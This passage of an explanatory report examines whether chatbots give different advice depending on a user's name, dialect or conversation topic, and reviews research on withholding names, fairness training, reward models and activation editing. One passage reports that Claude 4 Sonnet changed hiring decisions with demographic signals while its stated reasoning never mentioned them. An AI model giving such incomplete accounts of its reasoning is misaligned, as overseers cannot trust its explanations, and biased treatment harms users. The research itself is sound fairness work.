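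The table applies the formula to the earlier probabilities, with β = 1 and four invented rewards. The stereotyped answer is preschool projects for Ashley and engineering projects for Anthony.

| Reward | Preschool for Ashley | Preschool for Anthony | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Minus 1 for the stereotyped answer | 27% | 23% | 4 points |
| Plus 1 for the stereotyped answer | 73% | 4% | 69 points |
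| Plus 5 for preschool, whoever asks | 99% | 94% | 5 points |

The second row shows that penalising stereotypes can nearly remove the effect of a name, and the third shows that rewarding them can increase it. In the last row, the reward doesn't depend on the name, and the gap shrinks only because the model becomes almost certain to give everyone the same answer. Some of the reduction in stereotypes that OpenAI measured after reward training may have happened this way.

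Training can reward guessing without anyone intending it. Suppose users give 1 point for five projects in their own field, 0.5 for a list that covers both fields, and nothing for the wrong field. If 60% of Ashleys want preschool projects, guessing preschool earns 0.6 on average, compared with 0.5 for the mixed list, so training favours the guess even though 40% of Ashleys get the wrong projects.

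Automated graders may reward personalization more than users do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT requests. One answer in each pair was written with access to their stored memories and the other without. When people had a strong preference, they chose the answer that used memories 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67.2% of the time, and the Skywork reward model chose it 81.1%. People also tended to dislike answers that assumed more about them than the request established.

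Training a chatbot on Skywork's scores would therefore encourage it to personalise more than its users want. The researchers did not test this prediction by training such a chatbot. They also selected pairs in which the memories had made a substantial difference, and the memories covered much more than names. Still, the result suggests that rewards from another model can encourage guesses that users would not reward.

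### Why ignoring a name only sometimes is harder

A model that never uses names can follow one rule for every request. A model that should use them only where they are relevant has to meet two different targets:

- for a relevant request, p(y | x, n), which depends on the name;
- for any other request, the average of p(y | x, n) over names.

A model can't learn the second target directly from ordinary text, because each passage contains particular names and doesn't show how it would have continued on average across different names. Training also can't just remove what the model has learned about names, because some of it is useful. Knowing that Ashley is usually a woman's name helps with pronouns in a story, though it shouldn't affect salary advice. Both targets can apply within one answer. For example, a model writing to an employer for Ashley has to sign her name without letting it influence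 the salary requested.

The model also has to judge correctly whether the name is relevant, and if most requests don't need a name, misuse will be the more common mistake. For example, if 50 requests in 1,000 need the name and the model judges relevance correctly 99% of the time, then in every 2,000 requests it will fail to use the name about once and use it improperly about 19 times.

Telling a model to be selective about using memories helps only a little. In the memory study, one prompt told the chatbot to use memories only when they would meaningfully improve the answer. Users preferred the resulting answers 43.3% of the time and the answers without memories 40.6% of the time, and the rest were ties. A prompt to personalise whenever possible did worse, with users preferring its answers 34.6% of the time and the answers without memories 49.3% of the time.

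Users' standards are not fully stable either. When ten of the participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side in 74% of those where they had first expressed a strong preference. A reward model trained on participants' choices predicted strong preferences 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) treats the use of memories as a separate problem of working out what the user means. Their method corrected 80% of the bad cases they had observed in a large commercial assistant.

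## Would it be enough to keep the name from the model?

If the model never receives a user's name, the name can't affect the answer. A developer can arrange this by changing only the software around the model. But names can turn up in unexpected places, and a user's dialect, style and topics can hint at their group even when the name is missing.

Let c stand for everything the model receives before it answers. If c would be the same whatever the user's name, then p(y | c), the probability of any answer y, would also be the same. This is full name invariance, and it holds for every request, including those nobody has tested. A name-swap test provides evidence only about the names and requests it includes.

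The condition also rules out anything derived from the name. If a program reads "Ashley", stores "the user is probably a woman" and then deletes the name, c still depends on it.

### Four ways to withhold a name

The simplest policy is never to store names. ChatGPT's Memory also saves names that users mention in passing, so a filter would have to catch the name in a draft ending in "Best wishes, Ashley" as well as in "My name is Ashley". The policy would keep the name out of later chats, but not out of the chat in which the user types it. Users would also have to give their name again for every letter.

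A developer can instead use software that replaces the name with a placeholder, such as USER_NAME, before the model reads the request, and puts the real name back into the finished answer. For example, the model can end Ashley's letter with "Kind regards, USER_NAME" without having read "Ashley". Apart from the restored name, users who send otherwise identical requests have the same probability of getting any given answer, as long as the software finds every occurrence of the name and uses the same placeholder for all users.

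Placeholders fail when the task depends on the name itself, as an acrostic does. They can also give the name away. If a user named Anthony asks for "films with Anthony Hopkins" and the software replaces his first name, the model gets "films with USER_NAME Hopkins" and can easily work out the name. Names such as Will, Grace and Mark are also ordinary words, so replacing every match would garble many requests. The grammar around a name can still reveal the user's sex, as in "USER_NAME finished her degree in 2024".

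Another option is a relevance check, a separate program that supplies the name only if the request needs it. The check must run without access to the name, because otherwise the name could influence whether the model receives it. Withholding the name guarantees that it can't affect the response, but once the check supplies it, nothing limits how the model uses it. If a cover letter needs a signature, for example, the name could also affect the paragraph about salary.

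The check can be strict, since a user can easily fill in a missing signature. It also works better with a placeholder. The model then gets the placeholder for letters and forms, and the real name only for questions about the name.

Finally, the software can run the request under many names and average the predictions. With k names, n₁ to nₖ, the probability of the next token t is

q(t) = (1/k) × [p(t | x, n₁, text so far) + … + p(t | x, nₖ, text so far)]

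The software draws a token from q, adds it to all k copies of the text and repeats. If the list of names is the same for everyone, the answer can't depend on the user's own name. In the "ece" example, the chance of preschool projects, 48% for Ashley and 5% for Anthony, would become 26.5% for both, assuming a single token determines the field.

Each token now takes k model runs. With 20 names, a 500-token answer requires 10,000 predictions instead of 500. Picking one name from the list at random and writing the whole answer under it takes only one run per token. Over many requests, this produces exactly the average of the k sets of whole-answer probabilities. It provides the same guarantee as averaging at every token, though the two methods aren't quite the same.

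Both versions could sign Anthony's letter with somebody else's name, unless the software also uses a placeholder. They also leave the stereotypes in place and spread their effects evenly across users, so every user sometimes gets an answer meant for someone named Ashley.

Leaving the name out is simpler than averaging over names, but a model may treat a missing name as a sign of a particular kind of user, which is one argument for averaging. However, Weeber and colleagues found that models judged medical claims less accurately when the user's message included a name than when it had no cue at all. Averaging would probably not avoid that loss of accuracy, because every run would contain a name.

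### Names in an agent's working material

Suppose Ashley Garcia asks an AI agent with access to her accounts to chase an unpaid invoice. The software replaces her name in the request, but the agent then opens her inbox and finds an address beginning "ashley.garcia", a dozen messages that start "Hi Ashley", and an attachment called "Garcia_invoice_March". Any one of these reveals at least part of her name, so replacing it in the request doesn't guarantee that the model won't see it.

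A filter between the accounts and the model could replace names in everything the agent reads, and restore the real address when the agent sends a message. But it would have to be extremely reliable. If names occur 200 times in that text, and the filter has an independent 99% chance of catching each occurrence, the chance that it catches them all is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

Some occurrences are also much harder to catch. A friend may write "Ash", and a scanned contract may contain the name only as an image. A message from Ashley's brother Miguel Garcia reveals her surname and hints at her family's background, but removing his name too would make it harder for the agent to tell her correspondents apart.

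Deleting the name partway through a conversation may not remove its influence. If the model read "Ashley" in the first message and suggested preschool projects, those suggestions are still in the conversation when she sends the second. A stored summary such as "interested in early childhood education" may also reflect her name if the program that wrote the summary had read it. To prevent this, the developer has to withhold the name from the start, and from every program whose output later reaches the model.

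Keeping the name from the model is realistic in a short chat without attachments. But if an agent has worked in someone's accounts for months, it's safer to assume that the name appears somewhere in the material it has processed.

### What a real conversation gives away

Even perfect removal doesn't make the average answer the same for every name, because people with different names write different things:

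P(answer | name) = the sum, over all contexts c, of P(c | name) × p(answer | c)

Suppose that 30% of Ashleys and 10% of Anthonys have told a chatbot about a tight budget, and that the chatbot suggests salaries $1,000 lower to users who have done so. Its average suggestion to Ashleys is then $200 lower than to Anthonys, even though the model has never received a name.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) looked for differences of this kind using PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and 21 chatbots. The participants had reported their gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. The researchers placed each conversation before each of 534 questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, which made about 4.3 million prompts for each of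 two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Each question was worded the same for every user, and the right answer was not supposed to depend on who the user was.

In some of the five areas, the models' answers differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half the questions. Chance alone would produce significant differences on about 5%. Both models suggested lower salaries to users who were not white, and both were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. Both also tended to recommend medical attention more often to non-white users than to white users, except for users of mixed ethnicity.

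These differences were common but mostly small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. With thousands of conversations per question, even a slight shift in the probability of "yes" can be statistically significant. For the medical and legal questions, the researchers also chose the versions each model was least certain about, where answers are easiest to change.

It is also unclear what the models were responding to. The researchers did not check whether any users had stated their identity in the conversation. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so the results for Black users may reflect region more than race, and they are weak evidence about Black Americans.

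### Group or topic?

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, largely repeated the experiment with three other models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. They added 26,521 conversations with people in India and the United States, and recorded the models' answers instead of the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

Where salary suggestions differed significantly, the gap between the two most different groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Those groups got different answers to at most 2.5 in 50 of the other questions. Individual conversations changed the suggested salary far more, by up to $20,000.

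The models probably weren't working out who the users were. The researchers asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven characteristics of each PRISM user from the conversation. Gender and English proficiency were the only two for which it did better than always guessing the most common group. For ethnicity it scored 68.4 out of 100, while always guessing the most common group would have scored 73.2.

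The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. The table shows the average difference between Gemma's salary suggestions to two PRISM users.

| | Same group | Different groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group who discussed the same topic differed by $1,494. Being from different groups adds $3 to $14 to that difference, and discussing different topics adds $173 to $184, so most of the variation comes from something else. PRISM sorts conversations into only 22 topics, and finer categories would probably explain more.

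Because groups talk about different things, topic can affect them differently. Younger people discussed job searches more often, and conversations about job searches led to lower salary suggestions. Some other links are hard to explain. For instance, users who had chatted about their pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor.

Neplenbroek and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that topics are the "primary driver of demographic bias". When they added topic to their statistical model, the influence of the demographic characteristics fell by only about 14%. That drop may understate topic's role, since the model already included counts of topic-related words. Still, topic is much better established as a cause of differences between conversations than as the main cause of differences between groups.

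Models can infer a user's group when the hints are strong enough. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, three of the same researchers wrote 14,000 artificial chats in which users mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them stereotypically linked to a particular group. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect which group the model associated with the user. The probe classified Gemma 2's user as Asian 7.4% of the time after neutral chats and 98.8% of the time after chats full of items such as miso soup.

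When the user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama 3.1 wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A developer who only asked the model what it had inferred would miss this association.

With the activations altered to represent "no information", the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when they answered such indirect requests.

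Real conversations seldom contain six stereotypes in a row, which probably explains why the 2026 study found so little sign of inference. If an assistant stores a user's favourite foods, hobbies and family events for years, those stored details may be more like the artificial chats.

### Dialect and style

Dialect can also affect a model's judgements when no name is present. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave models tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or in standard American English and asked about the writers. One set paired 2,019 AAVE tweets with translations that kept the meaning. They tested 12 model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and never mentioned race.

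In a hypothetical trial where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the AAVE writers and 62.1% of the others. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the AAVE writers and 22.8% of the others. GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans included "intelligent" and "ambitious" when the researchers asked about them directly, but its strongest associations with writers of AAVE included "suspicious" and "ignorant".

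A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggested that training on human feedback had improved what the model said about Black people but not its judgements of African American Vernacular English. The developers had presumably trained the model to avoid the racism that raters would notice.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. All three rated the AAVE versions as less intelligent and less articulate, with a medium-sized effect for articulateness. The gaps generally grew when the model saw both versions together. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested linked dialect speakers to negative traits, so the problem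 extends beyond American English.

These three studies test how models judge a writer or a text, which is third-person fairness. A model that rates a tweet as inarticulate won't necessarily give its author worse advice. The evidence about users is more mixed. When Tonneau and colleagues rewrote requests in AAVE, the advice often changed, but how much it changed and whom it favoured depended on the model and the question.

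Style can affect answers within standard English too. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared requests phrased in ways historically associated with women or with men. The phrasing associated with women, which included hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?") and expressive adjectives, got simpler and less formal answers. Some users may like an answer that matches their tone, but someone who hedges out of politeness hasn't asked for a simpler explanation.

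### Withholding more than the name

A developer could have another model rewrite every request in plain standard English. If two requests became identical, their answers would have identical probabilities, just as with names. But the rewriting model would still receive the original, and it might rewrite one dialect incorrectly more often than another. It might also delete a hedge that expressed real doubt, such as the "I think" in "I think I took two pills".

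The software can't remove the topic of the request, since the model has to know what the user wants, but unrelated earlier conversations are much easier to remove. If someone asks what salary to request, the software can leave out last week's chat about pets or holidays so that it can't affect the figure. The model may also lose something useful this way, such as a medical condition the user mentioned months ago.

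If the software can withhold the name completely, the model can't treat users differently because of their names. Most of the risk that it treats groups differently remains, because names are among the weaker cues to a user's group. A chatbot that never receives names will pass every name-swap test, even if it suggests lower salaries to people who write in AAVE.

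## Can a model be trained or altered to ignore a name it has read?

Developers can weaken a name's influence on a model that has read it, but none of the methods tested so far removes that influence for every request. They can tell the model to ignore the name, train it to give similar answers under different names, reward it for avoiding stereotypes, or edit the numbers it computes as it reads. The evidence is mostly indirect, because the experiments usually stated a person's race or gender, or used job applicants' names, instead of testing the user's stored name.

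### Telling the model to ignore it

ChatGPT already had such an instruction in its system message in 2024, which described the user's profile as "not relevant to 99% of requests". The version that Eloundou and colleagues published also required the model to "quietly think about" how closely a request related to the profile before deciding whether to acknowledge it.

A model can follow this instruction not to acknowledge the profile and still let the name affect its answer, for example by giving Ashley preschool projects without mentioning her name. The researchers do not report a comparison with and without the message, so it is unclear how much it helped.

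*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested similar instructions on 65 yes-or-no decisions about another person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had eight versions that gave the person's race and gender and one "blind" version that gave neither. The paper measured how far a model leaned toward "yes" in log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of "yes", 1 means 73% and 4 means 98%. The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from the blind ones.

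| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, which the model would have given without the information. But the instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, and with the rewritten version no significant difference remained. An instruction can have both effects if it pushes the answers for all groups in the same direction, bringing the model closer to name invariance but further from its blind answer.

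For fairness between users, equal treatment matters more than matching the blind answer. But a shift of several points in log-odds can turn a probable "no" into a probable "yes", so the instruction may change decisions that were already sound. GPT-4.1's fall from 10 to 6 may be less serious than it looks, because "yes" is still almost certain at 6.

The researchers also let each model put the question to a fresh copy of itself. This withholds the information from the copy, but only if the model redacts it first. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted its copy in only 24% of cases, and a third of its messages to the copy still contained gendered pronouns.

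Instructions that work in a simple test can fail in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen résumés on which the applicant's name signalled race and gender. With any of four anti-bias instructions, the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then kept the instructions but added details such as a real company's name, location and culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

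The gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, the reverse of the racial gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of itself caused the gaps, but removing it made little difference.

The models' stated reasons didn't show that demographics had affected a decision either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender in those cases.

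### Training on pairs of names

A more direct method is to run each training request under two names and penalise the model when its predictions differ:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average over tokens of D(prediction given Ashley, prediction given Anthony)

Both predictions follow the same request and the same text so far. D is usually the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities are from their average and is 0 when they are identical. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

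Suppose again that preschool projects follow Ashley with probability 0.5 and Anthony with probability 0.1. D is then 0.147 bits, which is exactly how much a text predictor's average loss increases if it ignores the name. The penalty therefore cancels the gain from using the name.

The penalty still can't close the gap completely if the ordinary loss is text prediction. Starting from identical predictions, a small gap lowers the ordinary loss in proportion to its size, but the penalty grows only with the square of the gap, so the total loss is always lowest with some gap. In the example, that gap is about 20 percentage points with λ = 1 and about 4 points with λ = 9, compared with 40 points without a penalty. A developer can avoid this problem by training on example answers that don't depend on the name.

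Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) used an early relative of this method in *What's in a Name? Reducing Bias in Bios without Access to Protected Attributes*. They trained systems much simpler than a chatbot to predict a person's occupation or income bracket, and penalised any correlation between the probability of the right prediction and a vector representing the person's name. They used the names only to calculate the penalty, so the method discouraged the systems from relying on other details that tend to go with certain names.

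On the income data, the gap between how often the system was right for men and for women fell from 0.299 to 0.163, while its balanced accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 79.0%. A stronger penalty cut the gap to 0.046 but lowered accuracy by 7.3%. Removing the gap entirely would have reduced accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing between two income brackets.

That was an easy test, because the researchers made up the names to match each person's recorded race and sex. On real biographies, the gender gap fell only from 0.173 to 0.165 at best. One version of the system learned to treat people more alike mainly on the biographies used for training, where the gap was 0.05, compared with about 0.11 on new ones.

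The newest results for chatbots come from Demir and colleagues, who used paired prompts that state a person's race or gender. They trained a small Qwen model with rewards, which made its answers more helpful but also more different between groups.

One cause was the reward model, which scored answers slightly higher under the prompt they were written for than under other prompts. This trained the model to tailor its answers to the group. The reward model also had a larger average preference for identical answers under "white" and "male" prompts, but this had no effect because training compares only answers to the same prompt.

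By contrast, OpenAI found in 2024 that harmful stereotypes fell sharply after the reward stage. The two results are compatible because the rewards were different, and Demir's model started from example conversations that never mentioned a person, so it had little bias to remove.

The penalty on token predictions helped on multiple-choice tests, but much less in open-ended answers. In one example, the user asked about the role of either a "male" or a "female" change management executive. The divergence between the predictions was only about 0.007, yet the "female" answer mentioned gender inclusion in section after section. The penalty compares predictions after the same text, so it has little effect once one answer includes a phrase that the other lacks. Each such phrase also makes related ones more likely.

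The method that worked best on open-ended answers compares average scores instead. It scores two sets of answers under the woman's prompt: those written for the woman, and those written for the man with the gendered words swapped. Training then brings the two averages closer together, and the same is done under the man's prompt. The overall preference for one prompt cancels out. The goal is equal quality rather than name invariance, because answers with different content can earn the same average score.

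None of the methods kept the differences as small as they had been before reward training. Demir and colleagues conclude that their methods slow the growth of bias without preventing it. Their word-swapping rules also leave names unchanged, so a developer would have to adapt the rules to include names.

Other researchers, whom Demir and colleagues cite, train a model to reproduce its own answer to the same prompt without the biasing detail. The method suits names well, because software can delete a stored name and leave a natural request. But it works only if the answer without a name is a good one. If the model treats users as white when nothing indicates their race, as two of the models in Tonneau's study seemed to, this training would give everyone the answer meant for a white user.

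### Rewarding the absence of stereotypes

Developers can also have a judge look for bias and turn its verdicts into rewards. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) built such a judge from 2,930 sentences with varying degrees of bias. They arranged the sentences in 9,000 sets of four and had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet take turns choosing the most and least biased sentence in each set. They used these choices to calculate a score for each sentence, then trained a small model to predict that score.

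They used the judge to train Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with no previous reward training. Phi-2 wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Even if all four were biased, the model could learn from the least biased one. The trained model did better on every bias test than models trained with two other common methods, and its score on a test of factual knowledge rose slightly.

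The judge was only a moderately good detector. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with an established tool's ratings of attacks on people's identity, compared with 0.38 for the best of five alternatives.

This approach has a more basic problem with names, because the judge sees only one answer at a time. Neither five preschool projects nor five circuit projects would be offensive on their own. The answers are biased if the user's name affects which projects the model suggests, so a judge has to compare answers given under different names.

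The developer then has to choose the penalty carefully. Let p be the probability that Ashley gets preschool projects and q the probability that Anthony does.

- Penalising stereotyped pairs, which occur with probability p(1 − q), can teach the model to give everyone engineering projects.
- Penalising the net stereotype rate, p − q, rewards the model most for giving preschool projects always to Anthony and never to Ashley.
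- Penalising the square of the net rate, (p − q)², works better, because it is lowest when both users have the same chance.

The second penalty fails because the net rate, though useful as a measurement, is a poor training target. Once training has removed the stereotype, the model can keep earning rewards by reversing it.

Training with a reward also passes the judge's mistakes on to the model. GPT-4o's ratings for Hispanic names agreed poorly with people's ratings, so training on them might remove differences that nobody minds and leave others that people would notice. If the developer then tests the finished model with the same judge, the test will miss the same differences.

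### Editing the model's activations

The remaining method changes what the model computes while it reads. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations. A researcher records the activations for many texts that signal women and many that signal men, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The researcher then scales the result to length 1 to get a direction, v, along which the two groups differ.

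To remove that component from a list of activations h, the researcher calculates

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h · v, the sum of the products of matching numbers, measures how far h extends along v. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but in an example with two, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h · v = 2.6 and h′ = (1.44, −1.08). The new list has no component along v, and its components at right angles to v are unchanged.

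However, zero can be far from the values a model normally produces along v. If women's names average 10 along v and men's names average 8, setting every value to 0 gives the later layers activations unlike any they normally receive. Karvonen and Marks found in early trials that setting the component to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They instead moved every value to the midpoint between the groups, which would be 9 in this example.

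They found the directions for race and gender from short artificial scenarios, then applied the edit to every token and every layer while four models screened real résumés. The gaps between groups were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even with the company details that had made the instructions ineffective. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

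The edit also worked when the résumé hinted at race through a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse or the mostly white Emory. This is good evidence that it changed more than how the models responded to the spelling of names. But the models only had to decide whether to interview someone other than the user, so the study does not show that two users would get the same story or the same career advice.

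### What linear erasure guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out what an edit of this kind can guarantee. A linear predictor multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They proved that such a predictor can do no better than a constant guess, by any standard convex measure of error, exactly when the average activations of the groups are equal. Subtracting the component along the difference between the averages achieves this. Their formula achieves it with the smallest average change to the activations:

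edited h = h − W⁺PW(h − average h)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The researchers can apply the formula at each layer in turn.

Two groups of names can have the same average activations and still differ in ways that carry plenty of information about which group a name belongs to. Suppose that along some direction the activations for men's names are always 0, while those for women's names are −1 half the time and 1 the other half. Both groups average 0, but squaring the activations separates them perfectly, since men's names still give 0 and women's names always give 1. A language model's later layers aren't limited to linear calculations.

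He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, identify another gap in the guarantee. Erasing the average difference between groups over all cases can leave the difference intact within each kind of case. The table shows average activations along one direction after the edit, for an invented chatbot example. In it, childcare questions make up 75% of requests from users with women's names and 25% from users with men's names.

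| Request | Women's names | Men's names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Childcare | 1 | 2 |
| Programming | −1 | 0 |
| Average over all requests | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages match, so the erasure has succeeded by its own standard, but the two groups still differ by 1 within each topic, and the model still has information about each request's topic. He and colleagues found this pattern with four image models after applying LEACE, and it was stronger when the task and the group were more closely related. They did not test language models. They also note that the guarantee covers only the data used to calculate the edit, so it may not hold for new requests.

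### Removing one hint among several

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied conversational cues instead of names. Their artificial users gave a cue, such as mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or asking about playground games, and then asked for five films. The researchers also wrote a neutral version of each conversation on the same topics.

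In five models, the study measured how much the cues changed the activations at the layers that mattered most for the answer. For some cues, this change closely tracked the change in recommended films, with a correlation as high as 0.87. Cues associated with white users did not significantly change the recommended films in any model.

The researchers then removed the direction for one attribute in three of the models, using an adjustable strength α:

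h′ = h − α(h · v)v

In one test on Qwen3-8B, this changed the recommendations 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics. On Mistral 7B, the instruction sometimes moved the recommended films toward the stereotype. But those comparisons used a strength of α = 5, which replaces the component with one four times as large in the opposite direction, whereas α = 1 would only remove it. The result shows that the direction influences which films the model recommends, but it overstates the effect of removal alone.

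Removing one attribute without disturbing another proved harder. In 18 tests, each conversation contained cues for two attributes, such as race and gender. Films associated with the targeted attribute became significantly less common in seven tests, but the effect of the other attribute stayed unchanged in only three of those. Even this count favors the method, because the researchers reported results at the strength that worked best in each test. In the clearest success, on Mistral, the share of films associated with the user's apparent gender fell by 17 percentage points while the share associated with race barely changed. On Qwen3-8B, removing race also removed much of the effect of age.

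Two cues together changed the films 28 to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. This could limit the benefit of erasing a name. For example, if a name and a dialect would each shift an answer by 10 points alone but by 14 together, removing the name's effect would reduce the shift by only 4 points, from 14 to 10.

### What else the model may lose

Some of the influence these methods remove is useful. Yan and colleagues warn that suppressing the direction for age could stop a model from recommending suitable films to a child. OpenAI's researchers write that "the point is not to simply ignore" what users have stored. A user who has asked for Spanish in the feminine form would not want an edit that made the chatbot ignore that request.

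An edit applied to every token affects how the model represents everyone mentioned in the conversation, not just the user. If Anthony wants a birthday message for his sister, removing gender from the activations could weaken the model's representation of her gender as well as his. Karvonen and Marks aimed to stop race and gender from influencing decisions without erasing the concepts, but they tested general knowledge and hiring decisions, not tasks like this one.

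Training can also make a model worse at recognising real differences between groups, the ability that difference awareness measures. Demir and colleagues tried to prevent this by applying their best method only to prompts that should get the same answer and using ordinary rewards for the rest. Judges still rated the model's open-ended answers well where the group mattered. But on multiple-choice questions that called for a distinction, it gave fewer right answers than the model trained only with ordinary rewards.

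Sensitivity to names can return when the task changes, so a developer who has removed it from cover letters can't assume it is gone from travel advice. In the same experiment, the selectively trained model's yes-or-no decisions differed between groups as much as the ordinary model's, even though its open-ended answers were more consistent. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to edit race out of two small models, which roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompts followed a different template.

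### How much testing would be enough?

Harmful stereotypes were already rare in OpenAI's models in 2024, which makes any improvement hard to confirm. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent comparisons. For a rate of 0.1% and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0005², or about 15,000. A separate estimate for each of OpenAI's 66 tasks, for men and women and for three pairs of racial groups, would take about four million comparisons.

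Measuring the net rate takes slightly more comparisons, because reversed stereotypes add noise. If these are a tenth as common as stereotypes, as they were for GPT-4o-mini, the number rises to about 19,000. If a new training method halves the rate, from 0.1% to 0.05%, a tester needs about 47,000 comparisons for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Generating more answers to the same requests only partly makes up for having few requests. Two answers for each group make four pairs, but all four come from the same wording and may share its quirks. More comparisons also don't correct a biased judge. If the judge misses half of the stereotypes, the estimate will be about half the true rate at any sample size.

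If a tester finds no stereotypes in 15,000 comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as 0.02%, or 200 in every million answers. That limit applies only to stereotypes, and only for requests like those in the sample and the names the tester used.

Name invariance is a much stronger claim, because it covers every request, every name and every kind of difference. No finite number of matching answers can prove it, because a single clear counterexample among the untested cases would disprove it. A tester who tried the "ece" request only with "some" instead of "5" would have missed the counterexample and concluded that the name made no difference.
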